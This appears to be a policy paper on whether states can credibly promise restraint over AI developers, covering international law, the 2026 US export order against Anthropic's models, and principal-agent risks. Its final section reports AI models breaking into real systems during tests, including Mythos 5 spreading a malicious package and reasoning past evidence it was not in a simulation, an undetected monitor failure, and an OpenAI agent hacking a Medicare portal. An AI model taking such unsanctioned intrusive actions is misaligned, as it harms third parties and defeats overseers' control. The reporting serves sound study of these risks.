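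| Wording | The developer acts unasked | The government later adopts the attack | The government buys the attack tool but leaves it unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will not use AI against you" | No breach | Breach | No breach |
| "We will not acquire or direct such use" | No breach | Breach, if prolonging the attack counts as directing it | Breach, on a broad reading of "acquire" |
| "We will ensure that no one under our jurisdiction does so" | Breach if the state promised a result. If it promised only reasonable efforts, breach if it failed to make them | Breach | No breach |

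In "we will not use AI against you", "we" most naturally means the government and those who act for it. The developer was not acting for the government, so the government has not broken its promise, even though the grid is down. The forgoing state has no remedy under the assurance, but it can ask Washington for an explanation. If officials knew of the operation and did nothing, it can also bring a claim for lack of due diligence, though it may struggle, as Bosnia did, to prove that reasonable steps would have prevented the harm.

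Adding "acquire or direct" to the assurance doesn't help in this case, because the government did neither. The wording is still useful because a state could break the assurance just by making a purchase, before anyone is hurt. It suits a forgoing state that mainly fears the government will buy from AI developers.

Only the "ensure" wording covers the developer. If the state has promised a result with that wording, it breaches the promise when the grid goes down, because under International Law Commission article 14 a duty to prevent an event is breached when the event occurs. The state must then have the operation stopped if it is still running, offer guarantees against repetition where the circumstances call for them, and make full reparation, which here would mean restoring the grid as far as possible and paying for the remaining damage.

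A promised result should also leave the forgoing state with less to prove when it claims compensation. It would have to show that the attack caused its losses, but not that better supervision would have prevented the attack. Bosnia's claim for compensation failed because it could not show the equivalent of the latter. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) divides causation into factual causation (would the harm have occurred anyway?) and legal causation (was the link direct and foreseeable enough?). The cost of damaged transformers would easily pass both tests, but a fall in foreign investment two years later might fail the second.

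A government that has promised a result from its companies would struggle to excuse a breach by arguing that the developer was beyond its control. Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event makes performance materially impossible, but not if the state has assumed the risk of that happening. By promising the result, the government has probably assumed the risk that a company will disobey it.

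If the promising state refuses to make amends, the forgoing state can take countermeasures. It may suspend some of its own obligations towards the promising state, in proportion to the injury and without using force. If the assurance is part of a treaty and the breach is serious enough, it may also be able to suspend or end the treaty and resume frontier development. Resuming development is the remedy that best fits the bargain, but it does little for a state whose researchers left years ago.

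Getting a ruling would be difficult. The US withdrew its general consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1985, during the Nicaragua case, and never paid Nicaragua compensation. China has not given general consent. The assurance would therefore need its own clause sending disputes to a court or tribunal.

The plainest assurance, "We will not use AI against you", may add the least to existing law. For an attack on a power grid, it largely repeats a rule that most governments would surely accept, that a state may not black out another country in peacetime. Some go further. According to Lawfare, the African Union's common position, on behalf of 55 states, treats any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on foreign territory as unlawful. An assurance could add more against subtler pressure. Luo (2026), in *From Compute to Coercion*, warns that influence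 operations, cyber operations and autonomous surveillance can together constrain a state's choices without clearly triggering the rules on intervention or force. An assurance that named such conduct could prohibit it whether or not general law does.

### Treaties that already reach private companies

The closest precedent for a duty of the "ensure" kind is article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. It also requires the state to authorise private activities and supervise them continuously. The Soviet Union had wanted only states to operate in space, while the US wanted to allow companies too. The compromise allowed companies to take part but made their governments responsible for them.

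Many lawyers read article VI of the Outer Space Treaty to mean that private space activity counts as the state's own for the purposes of the treaty, so an injured state need not prove that the other state instructed or controlled the company. The International Court of Justice left room for this reading in 2007, when it said that the ordinary rules of attribution apply unless states have clearly expressed a special one. The International Law Commission likewise makes an exception for a "specific undertaking or guarantee".

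The treaty has not ensured that every company obeys its regulator. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm Technologies launched four small satellites on an Indian rocket after the US communications regulator had refused permission, partly because the satellites might be too small to track reliably. Swarm later paid $900,000 to settle the matter. If one of the satellites had hit a foreign spacecraft, the US probably could not have avoided responsibility by pointing out that it had refused permission.

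Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, instead requires each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory, or elsewhere under its jurisdiction, from doing anything that the convention forbids to states. The prohibition must carry criminal penalties, and these must also apply to the member's own citizens abroad. The convention supports this with inspections of private chemical plants. A member that never passes the law has broken the convention even if nobody makes a weapon. But if a member passes and properly enforces the law, and a criminal still makes nerve gas in secret, the member has not necessarily broken Article VII.

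The word "ensure" in an AI assurance does not settle which kind of duty a state has accepted. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states that must ensure the private mining companies they sponsor follow the rules have to use adequate means and make the best possible efforts, with more care for riskier activities. They do not have to achieve compliance in every case. A tribunal could read an AI assurance the same way, and the forgoing state would again have to prove what the promising state should have done. If the parties want a guaranteed result, the text should state that the promising state is responsible for its developers' acts as if they were its own.

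The assurances should also define "jurisdiction". An American developer can run a model on rented computers in another country, and an assurance that covers only American territory might not apply there. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on citizens abroad covers individuals but not companies.

### Domestic law and public declarations

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state may not use its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. A state that gave an assurance by treaty therefore could not excuse a breach by pleading that its constitution or statutes gave it no power over the developer. The US signed the convention but never ratified it, which makes little difference here because the same rule exists in customary law. A narrow exception covers treaties that a state's representatives had no authority under domestic law to conclude,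 if the violation of that law was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance.

The US has already lost an argument that its limited domestic powers excused a breach of international law. In 1999 the ICJ ordered it to take all measures it could to stop the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, while the Court considered his case. The decision lay with the governor of Arizona, and the federal government has limited power over state governors under the American constitution. Arizona executed LaGrand, and the Court later found that the US had breached the order. The International Law Commission cites the order in support of the rule that a federal state is responsible for what its component states do, whatever its constitution allows. An AI developer, unlike Arizona, is not an organ of the United States in international law, so the government would first have to accept responsibility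 for the developer. Once it had, its limited power over the developer would be no better an excuse than its limited power over Arizona was.

A state can also bind itself without a treaty. In 1974, while Australia and New Zealand were suing France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific, the French president and his ministers publicly announced that the tests would end after that year's series. The ICJ held in the *Nuclear Tests* cases that these statements bound France. A public declaration creates a legal obligation if the state intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts the declaration or gives anything in return. The Court infers that intention from the words and the circumstances, and it interprets statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom of action.

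The International Court of Justice reads a state's public promises narrowly. When France announced more nuclear tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen its 1974 case against France. The Court refused because the new tests were underground and the 1974 case had concerned tests in the atmosphere. A president who publicly promised that "America will never use AI" against a country might also bind the US, but the promise would not cover American companies.

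International law presumes that a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can speak for the country. If one of them declared a security assurance, a later government could not revoke it arbitrarily. This gives a state that forgoes something in reliance on it some legal protection against a change of leaders, though a leader willing to break the law could still ignore the assurance.

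### Who bears the cost of a breach

A state can therefore promise restraint on behalf of companies it neither owns nor directs, and the promise binds it under international law. But the Commission's articles govern state responsibility and impose no duty on the developer. The forgoing state's claim under the assurance is against the government that gave it.

A government that has accepted full responsibility has a strong reason to stop a developer from selling the means to coerce the forgoing state, because it could have to pay compensation. The developer's reasons to sell stay the same unless the government can use its laws, contracts or purchasing power to make the sale unprofitable.

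## Whether a government can make a developer comply

A government that takes responsibility for its developers' conduct must be able to stop a developer from doing something, compel it to supply something, supervise its work, and know which models it has. The US government is much better at stopping developers than at the other three. In June 2026 it led a developer to withdraw two models worldwide within hours. Its power to make developers supply something is largely untested for AI, and it mostly relies on their consent to supervise them and learn which models they have.

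### How Washington switched off two models

The government used export control law, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The bureau normally publishes rules that apply to every exporter. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers linked to China. It had never used one to control access to an AI model.

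On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing. The two were the same model with different safeguards, as were their later versions. Fable's classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests, passed most questions about cyberattacks and biology to an older model. Anthropic's launch post reported that outside testers had tested the classifiers for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour. It also said that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

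In a letter that arrived three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Broadly, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the US. The definition included British hospitals, the European Commission and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

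Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, that night. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in statute, and argued that this order did not meet that standard.

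Britain spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the restriction for everyone than for particular allies, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. That Monday, at a dinner opening the G7 summit in Evian, representatives of several members suggested to Lutnick a scheme to give "trusted partners" access. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes these talks as exploratory, and nobody agreed to anything. Anthropic had finally offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, but the order cancelled the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US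 government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter removing the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 listed American institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter did not mention Fable, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos while Anthropic and the government worked out how to widen access.

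By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It also offered them computing power for government research and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. An executive order earlier that month had only invited developers to give officials early access, so the export letter evidently helped the government supervise Anthropic as well as stop it.

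Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the first letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). A department that can act alone can impose a restriction quickly in an emergency, but it can also lift it just as quickly, which should worry a forgoing state that relies on the restriction.

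### Two accounts of the cause

The government blamed Anthropic's response to a jailbreak found by Amazon, an Anthropic investor. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied the jailbreak was serious and refused to fix it when officials raised it. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). Another official accused the company of "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

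The White House may have had a second motive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The company said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that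 every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic has the better evidence on how dangerous the jailbreak was. It named the models that could do the same thing, while the government published no technical case. But the evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests, and it doesn't settle how the company behaved on the phone that Friday. Some observers suspected the administration was punishing Anthropic for its separate quarrel with the Pentagon. Sacks denied this, and within two weeks officials had also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, which suggests their concern extended beyond Anthropic.

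### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Commerce's legal authority was less certain than Anthropic's quick compliance suggests. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the authority is plausible on its face but distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

| What the government controls | Whom this affects | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
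| The model weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and anyone abroad who would receive a copy | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who obtain those outputs | Arguably, if the output is information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Poorly, because a remote user never receives the model |

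Lutnick's letter covered the last of these. Under the regulations, a company exports technology when it sends the technology abroad. Releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, and lawyers call this a "deemed export". So the dispute is about whether someone who types a prompt and reads the answer has received any of the model's technology.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such access is probably not an export, because the user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. The export bureau explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not release it, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The essay also points out that Commerce's letter applied to every foreign person, although one of the provisions it cited concerns military-intelligence uses in a defined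 set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

Commerce could reply that access lets a rival copy the model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that engineers can laboriously reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations exclude the running version from the deemed-export rule. It is hard to see why the chance of copying should count for more with an AI model.

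In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. According to Rozenshtein, the House did so because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of online software. Some export lawyers find the government's case persuasive. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that officials who fear a jailbreak will put cyber capabilities in foreign hands can reasonably stop access first and examine the technical merits later. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

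The critics seem to have the stronger argument about ordinary prompts, but this did not help Anthropic's customers because the company complied within hours, as most firms facing criminal penalties would. Still, a security assurance is supposed to last for decades, and a power that works because nobody has had time to contest it is a poor basis for one. Congress could help by enacting the remote-access bill.

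Export controls would also be poorly suited to stopping a developer from using its own model to attack a foreign power grid, since the developer could do so without giving any foreigner access to the model. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, would fit better. It covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communications. Prosecutors could charge the developer's managers under it, though usually only after the damage had occurred.

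### Compelling a developer to supply

A government that has promised to help another state may need to make a developer provide something, because stopping the developer would not fulfill that promise. The main American tool for this is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War.

The Act once allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The government therefore can't simply seize a model's weights under the Act. It can still require a company to accept an order that the president considers necessary for national defence and to fill it before other customers' orders. It can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, and pay for new production capacity. The simplest use for AI would be an order for a developer's ordinary service on its ordinary terms. An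 order giving a government project priority access to a cloud company's chips would be similar.

Demands for something different from what the developer sells are a harder case. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written just after the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Act against the company, finds that the outcome depends on exactly what the government asks for. Under the Act's regulations, a supplier may reject an order for an item it does not supply, or an order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Suppose the Pentagon orders a model without the developer's usage policy, the contract terms that limit what customers may do. The government would argue that it is ordering the same product without those terms. The developer would answer that the restrictions are part of its regular terms of sale, or that an unrestricted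 model is a product it has never offered.

If the government ordered the developer to retrain the model to stop refusing certain requests, the developer's argument would be stronger, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. But courts have recently wanted clear language from Congress before accepting that an old statute gives the executive a power of great economic or political importance.

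No precedent settles the matter. The government used the Act to help boost supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic and speed up baby formula production during the 2022 shortage. But it has never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to force a company to make a product deemed unsafe, according to an expert quoted by Courthouse News. The criminal penalty for wilfully defying an order is small, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for a company worth $900 billion, though the prison term would matter to its chief executive. A court can also order the company to comply.

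Most of the Act's powers are also temporary. Congress had set them to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, which describes a bill to extend them by five years. They had already lapsed from October to November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A promise of help that rested on the Act would depend on Congress renewing the Act every few years.

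The power to compel could support a positive assurance to a forgoing state, but it makes a negative assurance harder to believe. The Act's definition of national defence includes helping foreign nations to protect critical infrastructure, so a president could conceivably order a developer to provide a model that finds flaws in the forgoing state's power grid, though nobody has tried this. But if the government can make a developer provide a model over its objections, the developer's reluctance to take part in an attack gives the forgoing state much less protection.

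### Supervising developers and knowing what they have

The US government briefly required developers to report on their largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the information-gathering power in the Defense Production Act to demand details of how developers trained these models, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

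His own administration asks developers to cooperate instead. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed on 2 June, the NSA's director uses a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask officials whether a model still under development qualifies. They may then give the government 30 days of early access and work with officials to choose which trusted partners get the model next. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) identifies three possible gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing weapons or planning influence campaigns would not qualify.

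Section 3 of the order disclaims compulsory licensing, but section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Ten days after the order, Commerce used one of those powers to require a licence for two new models. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path.

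OpenAI restricted its next release without receiving an export order, though it had just seen Anthropic receive one. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, but only for a small group of partners. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had requested this limit and that it had told officials who the partners were. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. OpenAI objected to making this arrangement the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad, but complied in the hope of a wider release within weeks. By mid-July, Sol was competing with Fable for subscribers, according to Willison's *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026).

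On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). The accord has four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only a start (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies have since agreed to form their safety teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for the controls are due a month later (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

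The accord would help a government check whether a developer's models were working as intended. It would help a forgoing state less, because the accord's commitment on hacking covers models that break into systems in unintended ways. A developer that deliberately sold an attack tool to a foreign client could pass every audit of that commitment.

Congress may yet require by law what now depends on developers' consent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion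 draft with one Republican backer, would go furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

The SAFE AI draft would be the most useful to a government that wanted to give an assurance, because officials inside a company could see a model that the company never intended to release.

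### China's levers over its developers

Chinese law gives the government more formal power to supervise developers and compel them to comply. Under the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company that offers the public a service able to shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. Regulators may inspect the company, which must then explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled the data and how its algorithms work, and provide technical help. For serious violations, regulators can suspend the service.

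Article 2 of the measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. As in the United States, a model that a developer keeps for its own use can therefore fall outside the main AI rules. So can a service that it sells only abroad.

Other laws help to close the gap. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to assist intelligence work in accordance with the law, and article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for that help. A Chinese intelligence agency that learned of a secret model would so have a legal basis for requesting it. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities, with compensation, once it has ordered a mobilisation. This power resembles the one that the US Congress let expire in 1953. Data centres would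 plainly count as civilian equipment or facilities, but it is less clear that model weights would.

The government can also control what leaves the country. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added certain recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports, so ByteDance needed Chinese approval to sell TikTok's algorithm. Officials often don't need a specific rule to act. That November they halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin.

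Analysts disagree about how far this amounts to steady control. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* quotes an analysis by the Center for a New American Security, which holds that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". Angela Huyue Zhang's *High Wire* (2024), a study of how China regulates its technology companies, describes a less orderly system, in which regulators swing between leniency and sudden crackdowns. On Zhang's account, Chinese control is volatile too, and a developer may operate largely as it likes until the leadership takes an interest.

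The Chinese government can also do little to stop people from using a model once its developer has published the weights. Kimi K2.7, which matched Fable on the disputed exploit, was freely available throughout the June shutdown.

If Beijing gave a negative assurance, the recipient would have reason to think Beijing could make its companies comply, but less reason to expect any of them to refuse an order to break the promise.

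### What the power to switch off does for a promise

Whether the US government's power to have models shut off strengthens an assurance depends on what the government has promised. Suppose it promises a forgoing state that it will contain American AI, keeping the most dangerous models away from that state's enemies. The June order is good evidence that it could, since two models became unavailable everywhere within hours, without the use of troops or the seizure of servers. But the order named only those two models and, by Anthropic's account, left all its others available, including Mythos Preview, which the company rated as nearly equal to Mythos 5 in most cases. Such an order also works only while the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud providers control.

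If the government instead promises continued access to American models, the same power makes the promise harder to believe. Most allies read the June order this way. An official French advisory council on AI called it "the materialization of the kill switch" and noted that people had warned of this danger for months. Fried, who quotes the council, observes that Europeans paid less attention to the risk of spreading a dangerous model than to learning that Washington could cut them off without consulting them. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, thought nobody had done anything wrong but said it would be a mistake for countries not to diversify, according to Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*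 (2026) that the order showed Washington no longer cared about its programme for exporting American AI to its partners.

The end of the order did not restore the allies' confidence. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out that Commerce can still withdraw access whenever it sees fit. An official from the United Arab Emirates told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls rather than have them imposed. Britain already had a £500 million fund for home-grown AI developers, and the shutdown gave its supporters a new argument. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expects Chinese models, especially those with published weights, to be an attractive backup for some purposes. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, he adds that no other country is close enough to the US in chips and data centres to make the administration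 hesitate. If he is right, the US loses little by cutting off its allies, and the theory of commitment implies that a promise not to do so is weak.

When these allies lost access, they talked about building their own systems or buying someone else's. Their reaction is only indirect evidence of how a state that had agreed not to build frontier AI would behave, because they were customers who had given up nothing in exchange for access. But such a state would have more to fear, because it would have no frontier developer of its own to fall back on. An assurance meant to persuade states not to build frontier AI could therefore fail if the state that gave it cut off an ally's access even once.

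A state that mainly fears an attack by the US government gains nothing from the switch. The export order restricted use by foreigners but not by American agencies. According to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. On 5 June, a week before the order, Trump had directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would apply to a developer that hacked a foreign grid, but it exempts the lawfully authorised activities of American intelligence agencies.

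The June shutdown does not seem to have reassured Beijing, since the Chinese social media post of August still included a demand for proof that American AI companies were regulated. When Lutnick began to restore access to Mythos 5, his list of approved institutions included US government agencies but no foreign governments.

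## How a developer could break a government's promise

A government can intend to keep an assurance and still fail, because it is partly promising how companies will behave. Economists would treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who has different interests and knows more. A car owner, for example, can't watch everything a mechanic does (hidden action) or tell how bad the fault was (hidden information).

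When a government gives an assurance about AI, the government is the principal and the developer is the agent. The developer could take hidden action, such as secretly selling a model to a forbidden client, or have hidden information, such as knowing that its unreleased model could shut down a power grid. Unlike a mechanic hired to repair a car, the developer may never have agreed to carry out the government's promise, and the government can't quickly replace it.

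Hidden action makes penalties less effective. Suppose the government threatens to fine the developer in the earlier example 100 if it sells a foreign client the means to coerce the forgoing state, a sale that would earn it 20. If officials catch half of all such sales, the expected fine is 50 and the sale isn't worth the risk. If they catch one in ten, the expected fine is 10, and a developer that cared only about money would sell.

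### Attacks and sales

There is no public record of an AI developer deliberately attacking a foreign state. The closest case may be Google's response to a break-in that it traced to China, years before it built frontier models. In January 2010 the New York Times reported that Google had gained access to a computer in Taiwan that it suspected of being the source. A developer with a model like Mythos could do far more. If thieves in the forgoing state stole the model's weights, for instance, the developer might break into their servers to destroy the copy and damage other systems in the process.

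Secret sales have a clearer precedent. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Japan had agreed with its allies not to export such machines, and its government did not mean to break that agreement, but the company got a licence by describing them as a simpler type. The allies learned of the sale only because an employee of a trading company involved in it informed on his colleagues. A Japanese court later fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, then about $16,000.

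A harmful AI sale could be harder to recognise, because the same access can be used for both defence and attack. In June 2026 Australia's government gained access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, according to Kate Chaney's *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), published on the website of an Australian member of parliament. If the forgoing state's main rival joined such a programme, the assurance would depend on how closely the developer monitored the rival's use of that access.

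### Losing the weights

A developer can also break a government's promise through carelessness. If the government has promised to keep dangerous models away from the forgoing state's enemies, a single theft of the weights may break that promise.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, explains why model weights are hard to contain. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Ordinary training also leaves many copies spread across chips. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a thief can run it on a few.

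The developer's own staff could extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than outsiders could. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files while secretly working with Chinese companies. The files concerned AI chips and data centres, not model weights, but an insider with the right access could copy weights too.

Barnett also points out that nobody has found a way to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. So a government could not undo a leak, or prove to a forgoing state that there hadn't been one.

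For some capabilities, though, theft may hardly matter. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals intelligence agency, noted that researchers had already used inexpensive open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos's techniques for finding vulnerabilities. Washington can't stop a forgoing state's enemies from downloading such models for free.

### Models that act on their own

A developer is itself a principal, since it relies on models and can't watch everything they do. Between July and September 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests, which nobody at the companies had intended.

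OpenAI's case came first. The Australian Signals Directorate said on 24 July that, during a test of hacking ability, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. Meta and Google later confirmed break-ins by their own models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

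Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and a fourth in September. In each, a Claude model had to retrieve a piece of secret data from a simulated target as an exercise. The instructions said it had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was misconfigured and left it connected. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds before release. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then entered a real security company's database.

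Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models seemed to have mistaken real targets for simulated ones. It withdrew that explanation in September. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked those systems, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had pursued the task recklessly and had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the exercise.

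The models weren't plotting against anyone, which is some comfort to a forgoing state. But Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company's first search of its records also missed the fourth incident, which dated from January, so Anthropic took about seven months to discover that one of its models had broken into someone's systems. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad. When Anthropic tried one of its newer monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the system failed to flag it because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

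Newer models do better but are far from reliable. In a recreation of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how well these simulated results predict real behaviour.

Cutting off internet access would have prevented these four incidents, but some tests and most useful work need it. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet for its own tests. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

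Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, when nobody has told them to carry out a cyberattack. An incident at OpenAI gives some reason to doubt this, though it didn't involve an Anthropic model. OpenAI's researchers asked an agent to research public spending on medicines, and it hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached non-public files, but that investigators had found no evidence that it reached personal information. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that it may have compromised three other government systems.

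The break-in happened on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it in mid-August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, when it emailed a public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) compiles this timeline from press reports and OpenAI's own account. It also reports that Australia's acting prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and that Altman did not mention the break-in.

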